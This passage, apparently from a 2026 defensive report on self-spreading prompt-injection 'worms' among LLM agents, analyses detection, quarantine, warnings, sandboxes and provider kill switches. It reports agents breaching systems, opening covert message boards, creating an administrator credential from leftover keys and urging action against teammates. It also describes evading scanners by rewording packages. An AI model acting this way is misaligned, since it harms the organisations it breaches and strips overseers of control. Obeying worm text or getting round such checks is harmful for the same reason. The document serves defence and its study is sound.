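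The timing of the visits suggests that OpenAI found the activity by 21 June and stopped it within about a day. collusion.wiki presents this as probable, because the researchers could see the wiki's public records but not OpenAI's internal ones. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, reports only that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before September. If the 21 June date is right, OpenAI noticed the activity four weeks after the first edit and five days after the surge, and outsiders learned of it 75 days later.

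Outsiders took three months to find the first site but only days to find many more. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had traced agents to 12 other websites by 9 September. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers joining the search within hours of the first report. Once one observer publishes an example, everyone else can search for the same pattern, so a delay in publishing also delays detection by others.

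The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, began looking for the same reason. In October it reported unapproved edits by agents it believed OpenAI ran (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). It also reported heavy automated traffic that may have contributed to a partial outage in May (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis*). The outage was obvious at once, but Wikimedia published its possible link to agents five months later.

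Detection time is harder to isolate in the Medicare case. The agent got into the portal in June, and the Australian government learned of it in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). Those three months include both the time OpenAI took to notice the breach and the time it took to report it. The same problem affects two incidents that OpenAI rated critical, which it did not discover or disclose until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

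Disclosure can depend more on how a company classifies an incident than on how fast it detects one. OpenAI treated the break-in at Hugging Face as a security incident and disclosed it the day after its response began, but it regarded the wiki activity as another instance of misalignment it had already documented, as SiliconANGLE reports. On 5 September the company acknowledged that it had no clear standard for reporting misalignment found during training, testing or use, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Without such a standard, an agent worm could go unreported, particularly if it had not yet caused visible damage.

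An alarm can also fail because the people who receive it decide not to act. On 27 June, a security tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to the message board that agents had set up on an internal server. They decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face followed in July, and OpenAI closed the agents' second board 22 days after the June alarm. Staff had no rule for what to do when agents that are meant to work separately start exchanging messages, so faster detection would not have helped.

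All of these delays are too long for the outbreaks modelled earlier. Even if each cycle lasted a full day, a shared filter would have to be active within about four days, and the quickest observer of the wiki took nine. The comparison is somewhat unfair because nobody was watching these sites for a worm, and the agents had chosen an almost abandoned one. A monitor built for the purpose, with a view of most agents and a response agreed in advance, could plausibly raise a useful alarm within one or two cycles. In 2026, most of the people who could see the activity lacked at least one of these.

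## Quarantining infected agents

When a monitor flags an agent, defenders can quarantine it by cutting it off from other agents until someone has checked and cleaned it. The other agents can keep working, whereas a circuit breaker halts a whole channel. But an agent is harder to isolate than a computer, which someone can unplug, because the agent's model may run on a provider's servers while its files are on its owner's machine and its messages are on several platforms.

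### What a quarantine has to cover

Stopping the agent's program leaves the more durable parts of an infection in place. In the restart test by Zhang and colleagues, AgentWorm's instructions survived five restarts in all 90 trials, and the harmful task ran again after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route of infection. A model more resistant than Minimax-M2.5, the study's default, might delete the instructions, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in other experiments, but defenders can't rely on that.

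A worm can also persist outside the startup file. In May 2026, conventional malware called Mini Shai-Hulud spread through about 323 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the malware added commands to the settings of coding agents and code editors. When a user started a session or opened a folder, these commands stole credentials and copied themselves into other projects on the machine. Clearing the agent's conversation or replacing its model would have left the commands in place.

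What an agent has sent or published can still do harm after the agent stops. The same paper describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which a model under test published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python code. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had downloaded and run the package, and stopping the model would not have recalled it.

The table applies the paper's advice on recovery to an agent worm.

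| What to isolate | What can happen otherwise | What to do before the agent returns |
|---|---|---|
| Running process | The agent, or another copy of it, keeps sending messages | Stop every copy and clear the conversation |
| Startup files | The worm returns at the next session | Restore them from a copy that the agent can't change |
| Memory and shared archives | A later search brings the text back, perhaps for a different agent | Block writing, then rebuild from records of known origin |
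| Installed skills (add-on packages) | A package reinstalls the worm | Remove them and reinstall approved versions |
| Credentials | Anyone with a copy can still act as the agent | Revoke them and issue new ones |
| Scheduled tasks | The next heartbeat starts the agent again | Suspend them all and delete any that the owner did not create |
| Messages already sent | Recipients read them and become infected | Hide unread copies and check agents that read the others |

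The paper recommends containing the agent before diagnosing it. Defenders should revoke credentials, block outside connections, turn off automatic forwarding and synchronisation, and make shared storage read-only. These steps work even if nobody knows where the worm is. Blocking a single channel is not enough against a capable agent. During the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents used paste sites, file-sharing services and an open proxy, switching to another when one failed.

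### Carriers

Harmful behaviour is a poor guide to which agents are infected. In a further test with four models, Zhang and colleagues stopped agents from running the shell commands that AgentWorm's harmful tasks needed. The tasks never ran, but the worm still got into the startup file in 75% of trials (79% without the block), and agents passed it on in 70% (76% without the block). The researchers call agents that spread the worm without running its harmful tasks asymptomatic carriers.

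A monitor that checks only for damage would miss all of these carriers. They can still infect agents that lack the block, and they may start doing harm themselves if their owners later loosen it. Defenders therefore have to look for the worm's instructions and for signs that an agent is passing them on.

The AgentWorm study tested an agent for infection by sending it a harmless, routine request in a new channel and looking for the worm in its reply. Defenders could run the same test with an isolated agent and a decoy recipient, but one clean reply would be weak evidence that the agent is uninfected, because infected agents don't always pass a worm on. In the chain experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents themselves left the worm out in 23% of meetings when it was in their startup file and in 68% when it was in another file.

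If each test contact is independent, three contacts would miss about 1% of carriers with the text in the startup file and 31% of those with it in another file. Reducing the second figure to below 5% would take eight contacts. Searching the files directly is faster if the owner allows it, but the search has to cover every store that feeds the agent's prompt.

### Isolating agents on slight suspicion

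If defenders wait until they are sure an agent is infected, it may already have infected others. *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2003) proposes isolating a machine at the first suspicious sign and releasing it automatically after a short, fixed time, even if nobody has inspected it. The paper compares this to the isolation of people with slight symptoms during the SARS epidemic. Because a false alarm interrupts a healthy machine only briefly, defenders can make the detector more sensitive and catch infected machines sooner.

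Suppose an infected machine spreads the worm for an average time of 1/λ₁ before the detector catches it, and the quarantine lasts for a time T. The share of infected machines in quarantine at any moment is then about

p₁ = λ₁T/(1 + λ₁T).

Healthy machines trigger false alarms at a rate λ₂, so by the same reasoning a share p₂ = λ₂T/(1 + λ₂T) of them is in quarantine. The worm can pass only from a free infected machine to a free healthy one, so the infection rate β in the spread equation falls to

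β′ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)β.

Zou and colleagues simulated a worm similar to Slammer. The detector caught an infected machine after 5 seconds on average and quarantined it for 10 seconds, which makes p₁ two thirds and slows the worm to about a third of its normal rate. Each healthy machine had two false alarms a day, so it lost 20 seconds a day. If healthy machines had instead waited a full day for an inspection after each false alarm, two thirds of them would have been in quarantine at any moment.

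Automatic release without cleaning cannot end an outbreak, because the released machines are still infected. The researchers meant it to gain time for repairs.

The example for agents uses AgentWorm's average of 3.15 new infections per infected agent per cycle, with a cycle of one hour. It assumes that the monitor catches an infected agent after it has run freely for 10 minutes on average, and that a healthy agent has one false alarm for every 24 hours it runs freely. The table uses the growth rate r that solves r = β − λ₁(1 − e^(−rT)), which accounts for infected agents returning after a time T. The formula for p₁ would not work here because it assumes that infections grow little during a single quarantine, and this outbreak is too fast for that. The equation for r ignores the slight protection that healthy agents gain while isolated.

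| Length of quarantine | Doubling time of infections | Time a healthy agent loses per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | None |
| 20 minutes | 35 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 1 hour | 74 minutes | About 1 hour |
| 4 hours | 4 hours | 3.4 hours |

Cleaning agents during quarantine can stop the outbreak altogether. An infected agent infects an average of 0.525 others in the 10 minutes before it is quarantined. If a share s of quarantines removes the worm, the agent goes through an average of 1/s of these 10-minute periods before it is clean, so it infects an average of 0.525/s others in total. The outbreak dies out if s is above 53%. Even perfect cleaning would not stop the outbreak if the monitor took longer than the 19-minute limit for an hourly cycle.

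Programs would have to do most of this cleaning. With 40,000 agents and about one false alarm per agent per day, people would need more than 3,000 hours a day to spend five minutes on each alarm. A program can compare a startup file with an approved copy in seconds and pass only unexplained changes to a person.

A short quarantine could fail for two reasons. Messaging platforms often store a blocked message and deliver it later, whereas a network worm's blocked connection attempts are lost. Platforms should therefore screen or discard an infected agent's stored messages before the quarantine ends, because releasing them unscreened would only delay the infections. An agent may also be idle for the whole quarantine. For example, a 20-minute quarantine could fall between two of OpenClaw's half-hourly heartbeats and have no effect on an agent that acts only on heartbeats. An hour is a more sensible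 minimum for such agents.

### Cleaning and return

The simplest way to clean an agent is to restore its files from a copy made before the infection and stored where the agent can't change it. If a worm goes unnoticed for a week, the last seven daily backups may contain it, and restoring an older one loses a week of legitimate notes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* therefore recommends rebuilding memory from individual records of known origin instead of restoring a whole database. It also recommends returning an agent's network access and messaging in steps, after tests.

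Sometimes the clean copy has to come from the software's maker. In July 2025, an attacker inserted destructive instructions into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant. A syntax error kept them from running. Amazon revoked the access token the attacker had used, removed the instructions and published a new version. Restoring the compromised version from a backup would have brought the instructions back.

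A cleaned agent can catch the worm again. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that once a worm has infected a sizeable share of a network, operators would have to reset most infected agents at once to stop it from reinfecting the rest. At AgentWorm's projected growth of 4.15-fold per cycle, a partial clean-up gains little time. If operators clean 90% of infected agents at once and then do nothing more, infections return to their old level after 1.6 cycles. If they clean 99%, it takes 3.2 cycles. These figures assume that most agents are still healthy.

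Cleaning one group of agents at a time can fail even if the worm could not survive in either group alone. *Compositional Threat Analysis* illustrates this with invented numbers. Each infected agent with broad network access infects 0.75 agents of its own kind and 0.40 more isolated agents. Each infected isolated agent infects 0.45 of its own kind and 0.55 with broad network access. The worm would die out within each group alone, but its reproduction number across both is 1.09 (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these four numbers), so the outbreak grows. Blocking 40% of the infections in one direction between the groups would bring the reproduction number below 1. Operators should therefore keep connected groups apart until both are clean.

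### Agents that cure each other

Papadopoulos and colleagues also saw agents clean each other. The researchers had added a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the startup files of healthy agents and asked those agents to help stop the spread. In many cases, a warned agent persuaded an infected one to rewrite its startup file. One cured agent noted that a fellow agent had caught the worm, and added rules for itself to be more sceptical and not to follow its own file blindly.

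Such cures could keep pace with a fast worm. Suppose a share w of agents carries the warning. An infected agent infects an unwarned agent with probability p at each meeting, and a warned agent cures it with probability q. The outbreak shrinks if

w > p/(p + q).

With AgentWorm's average p of 63%, 56% of agents would need the warning if half of the meetings with warned agents led to a cure, and 86% if one in ten did. The number of meetings per hour doesn't change these percentages, because more meetings speed up infection and cure equally. Cleaning by people doesn't speed up when agents meet more often.

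But the cure relies on the same weakness as the infection, which is that an agent will rewrite its startup file when another agent tells it to. An attacker could send a fake cure by telling agents that their files are compromised and supplying a replacement. The cured agent's new rules also included an instruction to consult other agents when unsure, which leaves it vulnerable to the next persuasive message.

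The risk grows if the cure also includes an instruction to pass it on. Its wording could change as it spreads, and nobody could easily withdraw it. Warned agents should also reject it, because they have been told to refuse any request they are asked to pass on. In August 2003, a worm called Welchia spread between computers, removing another worm, Blaster, and trying to install Microsoft's patch, but its own traffic overloaded many networks.

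It is safer for owners to install the warning and for warned agents to refuse and report the worm, while separate software restores the infected files. This is slower than letting agents cure each other. If nobody can intervene in time, a warned agent could ask an infected one to stop sending messages, which is less dangerous than asking it to accept new instructions.

### Hard cases

An agent that runs a critical service, such as hospital appointments, can't go offline for an hour without causing harm. Zou and colleagues suggested blocking only the network port with suspicious traffic and leaving a machine's other connections open. Similarly, an agent's owner could let it send only forms with fixed fields, such as patient number and appointment time, and block free text and changes to its files. These forms have no room for a worm's instructions. If the service depends on free text, the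 owner needs a clean standby agent or a person ready to take over.

An infected coordinator that hands jobs to 50 agents in one cycle would infect about 31 of them at AgentWorm's average success rate. Isolating only the coordinator would stop the team's planning while those 31 kept spreading the worm. Defenders should briefly isolate every agent the coordinator has instructed since it last tested clean, although about 19 healthy agents would lose working time.

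The coordinator should also have no power to impose or lift a quarantine. In the team experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, infected agents running on Gemini 3 Flash called for action against teammates that had not joined them. One declared a teammate hostile and urged others to lock down the shared code. Another proposed isolating a silent teammate and ignoring or overwriting its messages. An infected coordinator with quarantine powers could have carried out these plans.

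An attacker can get an honest agent quarantined by reporting it falsely, or by sending it the worm's text so that a scan finds the text in its inbox. Automatic release limits the harm from each false alarm, but the attacker can keep triggering new ones. If the attacker triggers one after every hour that the agent runs free, the agent will be isolated half of the time with one-hour quarantines and a quarter of the time with 20-minute quarantines.

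To make it harder for attackers to get honest agents quarantined, defenders can act only on what an agent sends and how it changes its own files, not on what it receives. They should treat other agents' accusations as tips to check. Once an inspection has cleared an agent, the same evidence should not trigger another quarantine. An attacker could still ask an honest agent for its opinion of a suspicious message and get it to quote the worm in its reply. An inspector then has to work out whether the agent is following the text or only discussing it, and a simple word search isn't enough to tell.

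## Protections that work without detection

Filters, circuit breakers and quarantine all start after somebody has noticed an infection. A protection already in place when the worm's message arrives needs no time to react, so even a very fast worm can't outrun it. Examples are a warning in an agent's instructions, a startup file that the agent can't change, and a sandbox. Their effect depends on how many agents have them and how reliably they work.

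### How many agents must be immune

An outbreak dies out once the immune share of agents exceeds 1 − 1/R, provided that immune agents are spread evenly through the population. In the AgentWorm projection of 40,000 agents, R averages 3.15 per cycle, which puts the threshold at 68%, or about 27,000 agents. For the most easily infected model, R is 4.2 and the threshold rises to 76%, or about 30,000 agents.

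Both figures cover only one cycle of infections. An agent that carries the worm for longer infects more agents, so the threshold also depends on how quickly operators remove the worm. If they clean a share g of infected agents per cycle, growth stops when (1 + 3.15(1 − v))(1 − g) = 1. The table lists the solutions for v.

| Share cleaned per cycle | Immune share needed, 3.15 infections per cycle | Immune share needed, 4.2 infections per cycle |
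|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | 76% |
| 20% | 92% | 94% |
| 5% | 98% | 99% |

So the familiar formula assumes fairly intensive cleaning. The higher figures assume that an infected agent meets five new partners in every cycle. If it keeps meeting the same five, it can infect at most five, and the threshold can't rise above 80%.

Making only some agents immune still helps. With half of them immune, the worm grows 2.6-fold per cycle instead of 4.15-fold and takes 6.3 cycles instead of 4.2 to reach 400 agents. This gives defenders about two more cycles to activate a shared filter.

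A protection that sometimes fails needs wider coverage. If it prevents a share e of infections, the required coverage is (1 − 1/R)/e. At R = 3.15, a protection that works 90% of the time has to cover 76% of agents. One that works less than 68% of the time can't stop the outbreak even if every agent has it.

### What uneven networks change

Some agents have far more contacts than others, which raises the threshold for protection handed out at random. Suppose that a tenth of agents contact 20 others per cycle and the rest contact 3.3, so that the average is still five. If busy agents also receive more messages in proportion, the worm reaches them early and spreads widely from them. The reproduction number is then the transmission probability times the average of the squared contact numbers, divided by the average contact number:

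R = 0.63 × 50/5 = 6.3.

Defenders who protect agents at random would have to cover 84% of them to end the outbreak. If they protect all the busy agents first, R falls to 1.26, and they can end the outbreak by also protecting 21% of the remaining agents, for a total of 29% of all agents.

*EpidemIQs* (2025), which presents an AI system that writes epidemiology papers, includes a similar example. At a reproduction number of 4, preventing an outbreak requires vaccinating 75% of the population if members are chosen at random, but about 11% if only the best-connected are chosen. The best-connected members made up 10.6% of the simulated network, so vaccinating all of them fell just short and a smaller outbreak followed. The example is not evidence about agents, but it suggests protecting coordinators, help desks and other busy agents first.

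Gaps in protection matter most when unprotected agents deal mainly with one another. If 80% of all agents are immune but one company has protected none of its own, a worm can still spread through that company at full speed. *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions Reshape Network Immunization Outcomes* (2026) describes the threshold for a network as the coverage that breaks it into disconnected pieces. It also argues for comparing vaccination schemes at much lower coverage, because the number of people they protect indirectly can already differ at that level.

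Cutting contacts is the other way to lower the threshold, but it can make agents less reliable at checking each other's answers. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) calculates how many partners an agent needs for a reliable majority vote and compares this with the number at which false claims start to spread. In some kinds of network, an agent can't have enough partners for a reliable vote without letting false claims spread. However, extra connections don't necessarily make spread easier if each agent sends a fixed number of messages regardless of how many partners it has.

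### Two tests of written warnings

The cheapest protection is a paragraph in the startup file. Two papers tested this and got very different results.

Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short paragraph to the end of OpenClaw's default personality file, warning the agent that many others carry self-spreading ideas, or "mind viruses", and that any request to do something and pass it on is one. A language model wrote the paragraph in one attempt. The researchers then tested four worms that spread well without the warning and made agents advertise a cryptocurrency, mark files in code repositories, delete a user's files or run an unknown installation script. None of the four spread among agents that had the warning.

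The team then searched for worms that could infect Claude Haiku 4.5 despite the warning. A second model, Kimi K2.5, rewrote the worms over 15 generations and could read the full conversations in which earlier versions had failed. It produced more than 150 versions, and none spread beyond one hop. A few agents carried out the requested action but refused to pass the worm on. The most successful version infected about 5% of its first targets. It presented the advertisement as a harmless test of whether files survive a restart and suggested that other agents might find the trick useful.

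Zhang and colleagues tested three warnings taken from what OpenClaw users write, running 180 trials of each across four models. The first advises general caution with links and outside actions. The second adds that text from other people, websites and documents is data and never an instruction. The third also names the startup files and forbids the agent to change them at the request of a message, a web page or an add-on package. The table gives the share of trials in which the worm's instructions were saved, run and passed on.

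| Warning | Links | Packages | Chat messages | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 81% | 59% | 65% |
| General caution | 45% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Outside text is data | 45% | 75% | 40% | 53% |
| Startup files are off limits | 25% | 50% | 35% | 37% |

Each figure rests on 60 trials, so the rise for packages between the first and second warnings could easily be chance, but the fall from 65% to 37% is unlikely to be. The strongest warning therefore prevents 43% of successful attacks, which is too few to stop the projected outbreak. With five contacts per cycle, an infected agent would still infect 1.85 others. The table also leaves out agents that passed the worm on without running its harmful task, so the warning may reduce spread even less.

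### Why the warnings performed so differently

The paragraph in *Mind Viruses* warns against copying, which every worm has to request in some form, while the strongest AgentWorm warning is against changes to startup files, which a worm can present as routine setup. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that their worms died out unless the instruction to spread was explicit and central, so a warning about that instruction targets something the worms can't easily change.

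The models also differed. Papadopoulos and colleagues worked mostly with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, while Zhang and colleagues tested their warnings on Minimax-M2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5. Some models may follow a warning more consistently than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaves as if it had a warning even when it doesn't, and a similar search for worms against it also failed.

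The route of infection explains at most part of the gap. Packages were the hardest route to defend, and *Mind Viruses* tested its warning only against messages between agents. But AgentWorm's chat messages closely resemble those, and they still succeeded in 35% of trials. AgentWorm could also retry after a refusal, although about three quarters of its successes without warnings came on the first attempt.

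Zhang and colleagues attribute the warning's failure to its position. In their records of failed defences, the model typically read the warning and the worm's instructions in the same file, gave them equal authority and followed the more concrete of the two. This may well happen once the worm's text is in the file, but it explains the difference between the papers less convincingly, because the warning in *Mind Viruses* was also in a file that the agent could edit and that worms usually targeted.

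Swapping the warnings between the two set-ups would help settle the question. Both teams have already used DeepSeek V3.2, so it is an obvious model to test in both set-ups.

| Main cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Wording | The warning about copying nearly stops AgentWorm's chat messages, with the same four models |
| Model | The same warning still fails often with those models, while Claude Haiku 4.5 resists AgentWorm with either warning |
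| Route | The warning about copying stops chat messages but not packages |
| Position | Either warning works much better in a part of the prompt that the agent can't edit |

Wording and model seem the most likely causes, but the published results can't separate them. Near-total immunity has therefore been shown only for particular worms and models. The search for worms that could get past the warning may also have been too weak. Even without a warning, the Kimi-based search had found no version of the file-deleting worm that spread with Claude Haiku 4.5, but Claude Code found one. Papadopoulos and colleagues accept that a worm might include a jailbreak that makes an agent ignore its instructions, but they expect small changes to the warning to defeat most such attempts.

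A warning takes almost no effort to install, so it is worth having even if it sometimes fails. But it could make agents refuse honest requests to pass something on, such as a manager's notice to a team, so owners should first test it on their agents' ordinary work.

### Controls outside the model

A control in the software around the model doesn't depend on what the model decides. Zhang and colleagues tested two such controls that OpenClaw already includes. One restricts shell commands, either by switching the shell off or by permitting only a short list of commands that read files and report the date. The other is a sandbox that runs the agent's tools in a temporary container.

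| Stage | No added control | Commands restricted | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm saved in startup file | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Harmful task run | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Worm passed on | 76% | 70% | 0% |

Restricting commands turned infected agents into carriers, because OpenClaw writes files through a separate tool that the restriction doesn't cover. With the sandbox on, the agent could still edit what looked like its startup file, but the edit stayed in the container and disappeared when the session ended. The zero results with the sandbox follow from this design, so they should hold for other models, but they would not hold for a sandbox that lets the agent write to its real startup files.

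The sandbox discards legitimate changes to the agent's files along with malicious ones, so the owner needs another way to keep useful notes. It also may not stop an agent from forwarding a worm in the same session that the agent reads it. Zhang and colleagues checked for transmission in a fresh channel, where the agent had to rely on its files. When Zha and Wang switched off file writing in one of their agent programs, their worm still spread. Without files, a worm has less time to spread because it has to reach another agent before the session ends.

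Scanning packages before installation is a weaker protection because attackers can rewrite them. Hermes Agent, a program similar to OpenClaw, checks new packages against more than 65 rules and loads their full text only when the agent needs it. The scanner blocked the original AgentWorm packages every time, but when Zhang and colleagues reworded them, they raised no alerts. The worm then completed its cycle in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for packages in OpenClaw running the same model. These barriers slow the worm, but with five contacts per cycle, each infected agent would still infect almost three others.

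Software can also check where a message comes from. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* tested signed messages in a system of six agents. Each message carried a cryptographic signature and a record of the agent that wrote it, the task that produced it and everyone who contributed to it. These measures cut successful injections between agents from 31% to 2.8%. Checking the content of messages wherever they enter or leave an agent cut injections hidden in outside material from 43% to 9.5%. A signature protects well against impostors, but an infected agent can sign the worm with its own valid key. The record of contributors is more useful against a worm, as long as the receiving software refuses instructions that began with an untrusted source.

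### How rarely owners use the controls

Even an effective control gives no protection while it is turned off. On 27 April 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected all the OpenClaw configuration files they could find on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found 104 files in 88 repositories and could analyse 82.

| Type of file | Number | Commands restricted | Sandbox on | Login required to reach the agent |
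|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' backups | 36 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Active deployments | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All valid files, including templates | 82 | 3 | 0 | 51 |

Many owners had evidently thought about security, but they had protected their agents against strangers logging in. A worm arrives as a message in a conversation the agent is already in, so requiring a login doesn't stop it.

People who publish their settings may not be typical, and 50 backups and deployments are a small sample. If they are typical, finding no sandbox among 50 is consistent with up to about 6% of owners using one, which is still far below any of the immunity thresholds above.

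The team also examined 393 ready-made personality files from two community collections. More than half contained no security advice. Fewer than five protected startup files against changes requested by others, though the paper elsewhere gives the number as zero.

Some owners had tried the controls and given up. Between February and April 2026, users reported 14 faults in OpenClaw's system for approving commands. In one case, permanently approving a harmless command also approved the whole shell. One owner spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and went back to an older version. Zhang and colleagues recommend shipping OpenClaw with the sandbox on, so that owners have to choose to remove it. Making the sandbox the default is probably the only realistic way to reach two thirds of agents before an outbreak. A model developer could also build resistance into a new model, which would protect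 every agent that switches to it without any work by the owner.

### RTW-A: blocking the sequence

A sandbox that discards everything is a blunt tool. Zha and Wang propose a more selective defence called RTW-A, which targets the sequence W(f) ≺ R(f) ≺ A that a worm needs. Text from an untrusted source may not be stored, read back into the prompt and then acted on. Software outside the model enforces this with four rules:

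1. The agent can't change the startup files that set its identity and core rules. Only an administrator can, through a signed update.
2. The software labels every other file that may contain untrusted text. It won't load such a file into the prompt while the agent can take high-risk actions, such as messaging other agents, running commands or changing its memory. An ordinary program may still check the file and report, for example, an error code.
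3. New memories go into a waiting area that never enters the prompt. The software promotes one to permanent memory only if it fits a fixed format, comes from a permitted source and has a limited scope, authority and lifetime. Free-form instructions don't qualify.
4. Once the agent reads something untrusted, such as a web page or another agent's message, the software counts it as contaminated. The agent may go on to summarise or analyse, but high-risk actions are blocked or need approval until its context is cleared or an outside check lifts the label.

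Under the paper's "No Persistent Worm Propagation" theorem, no attacker-controlled text can complete the sequence through any chain of agents or files. The proof has two cases. If the text is already in a file, the second rule blocks the agent from loading it, because that would be a read after an untrusted write. If the text is arriving for the first time, the agent has to be allowed to read it, but the fourth rule then blocks the action that would spread it.

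The main assumptions are that everything a contaminated agent writes counts as untrusted, regardless of content, and that the model can never remove this label. Nobody can reliably tell which sentence influenced a model's output, so RTW-A treats all of a contaminated agent's output as influenced. The theorem also requires that the software control every relevant read and every high-risk action, that labels survive restarts and file renaming, that the state initially assumed to be clean is clean, and that something other than the model decides when to lift a label.

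If these conditions hold, the theorem follows almost directly from the rules, but building software that meets the conditions is difficult. An agent with unrestricted shell access could read a labelled file without going through the software's checks, so such a system also needs barriers in the operating system. The proof also assumes that high-risk actions by a contaminated agent are blocked, whereas the fourth rule lets someone approve them. Whenever someone does, the guarantee depends on that person's judgement.

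The rules would interrupt much ordinary work. An assistant that reads a client's email could draft a reply but not send it without approval. A research agent couldn't reread notes it took from the web and then message a colleague. An agent asked to remember that all future invoices should go to a new address would probably have to refuse, because that is a standing instruction.

Zha and Wang tested RTW-A on one of their three agent programs. They report that it blocked every attack they had demonstrated and that agents could still do legitimate work, but they don't say how many ordinary tasks the agents completed. They also withheld their measurements of the added delay until the affected developers had fixed their software. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no later version of the paper and no independent test of RTW-A itself.

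*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) comes closest to an outside test of this kind of defence, though it proposes an alternative. It tests a simple stand-in that blocks sensitive actions whenever untrusted text is in the prompt. The stand-in stopped all three attacks on an agent's memory and allowed all four simple legitimate tasks. However, it also blocked all 13 legitimate actions in which trusted and untrusted text appeared together, such as paying a genuine bill when a stranger's note was also in the prompt.

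The paper's own method checks where each detail of an action came from. If an untrusted note supplies a bank account number, the software replaces it with the number on the trusted bill, or refuses the action if there is no trusted number. This method allowed 9 of the 13 actions and blocked all of the attacker's values. The tests used scripted scenarios. The stand-in for RTW-A allowed 0 of the 13 actions, but it cannot ask for approval as RTW-A can, so RTW-A itself might block less work.

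Finer tracking can fail because the software has to identify which earlier text led to each new note. In one test, the agent saved a note without recording its untrusted source, and the attack succeeded. A stricter setting stopped the attack but also blocked a legitimate reminder that the user had saved directly.

Such checks appear to take little computing time. Ouyang and Hou measured about 0.2 milliseconds to save a memory and 0.7 milliseconds to check eight of them, compared with at least 100 milliseconds for a typical call to a language model. RTW-A's checks may be similarly quick, though its rules differ. The time people spend on approvals is likely to matter much more. The OpenClaw owner who abandoned command approvals did so because they took 20 to 30 minutes a day, which suggests that some people won't tolerate even that much.

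## Shutdown by AI providers

An AI provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic can stop many agents at once, whereas quarantine works on one agent at a time and few owners install the available protections. Unless an agent's model runs on its owner's hardware, the agent sends every prompt to a provider. If the provider refuses to answer, the agent can't follow a worm's instructions or write to anyone.

Each AI provider serves agents in many organisations, so it could spot a worm's text recurring across customers and apply one filter to all of them without waiting for any owner to install anything. This works only if the provider sees enough of the outbreak, has the right to inspect the text, can tell victims from attackers, and acts before it is certain.

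### From a blocked phrase to a withdrawn model

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) divides a provider's options into full shutdown and limits on particular users, how often they may use a model, its features, and its uses. The table lists the measures that matter most against an agent worm, from narrowest to broadest. The times are rough estimates for a provider that has prepared each measure in advance.

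| Measure | Time to take effect | What it stops | Honest use it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a text pattern | Minutes, once someone has a sample and has tested the filter | Requests from any customer that contain the worm's text, link or package name | People who quote or study the worm |
| Revoke a key | Seconds to minutes | All agents that log in with that key | Healthy agents that share the key |
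| Suspend an account | Minutes | All of one customer's agents | All of that customer's work with the provider's models |
| Disable a tool | Minutes to hours | One ability, such as web access, for every agent | All work that needs the tool |
| Withdraw a model | Minutes for an abrupt stop, about a day for an orderly replacement | Every agent on that model, healthy or infected | Everything that depends on the model |

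A text filter can quarantine infected agents as well as stop new infections. If the provider refuses every request that contains the worm's text, an agent with that text in its startup file will be refused at every session until its owner cleans the file. A gentler filter would delete the matching passage and let the model answer the rest, but the provider would then be editing its customers' prompts.

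Refusing whole requests also gives attackers a new way to stall a healthy agent, by sending it the blocked text. Anthropic's developer documentation includes a harmless test string that makes Claude refuse any request containing it. Anyone who puts that string on a web page may interrupt Claude-based agents that read the page.

A key is a password that software sends with each request, and a company may run hundreds of agents on one key. Revoking it is quick, but the owner can create another within a minute, and an agent with enough access may be able to do the same. In July 2026 an OpenAI model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential, Axios reported. That credential was for internal systems, not for access to a model, but an agent that created a new model key in a similar way could undo a revocation.

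Providers can disable only the tools that run on their own servers, such as a built-in web search. They cannot disable OpenClaw's file and messaging tools, which run on the owner's computer.

A provider could replace a vulnerable model with a more resistant one instead of withdrawing it. If the new model deletes worms from its startup file, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, the switch might also clean some infected agents. Falling back to an older, weaker version is riskier.

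A provider can also cap the number of requests per hour. This slows an agent on every channel, whereas a messaging platform can limit only its own traffic. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a company does this to agents that steal trade secrets and run a destabilisation campaign. The company exempts approved customers such as emergency services and lifts the cap only after several months of tracing the attackers.

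### The provider's switch and the operator's

The operator of an agent, meaning the person or company that runs it, can have a kill switch that stops all of that operator's agents, whichever models they use. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells one that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). It also blocks the credentials the agent needs for its work. MuleSoft says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

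A provider's kill switch can stop agents run by many operators, but only those that use its models. It doesn't change the files on an owner's computer, so a worm can resume when the provider lifts the block. It may resume even sooner in OpenClaw, which lets owners list fallback models that take over automatically when the first one fails to respond. Revoking an infected agent's key could therefore switch the agent, with the worm still in its startup file, to a competitor's less resistant model.

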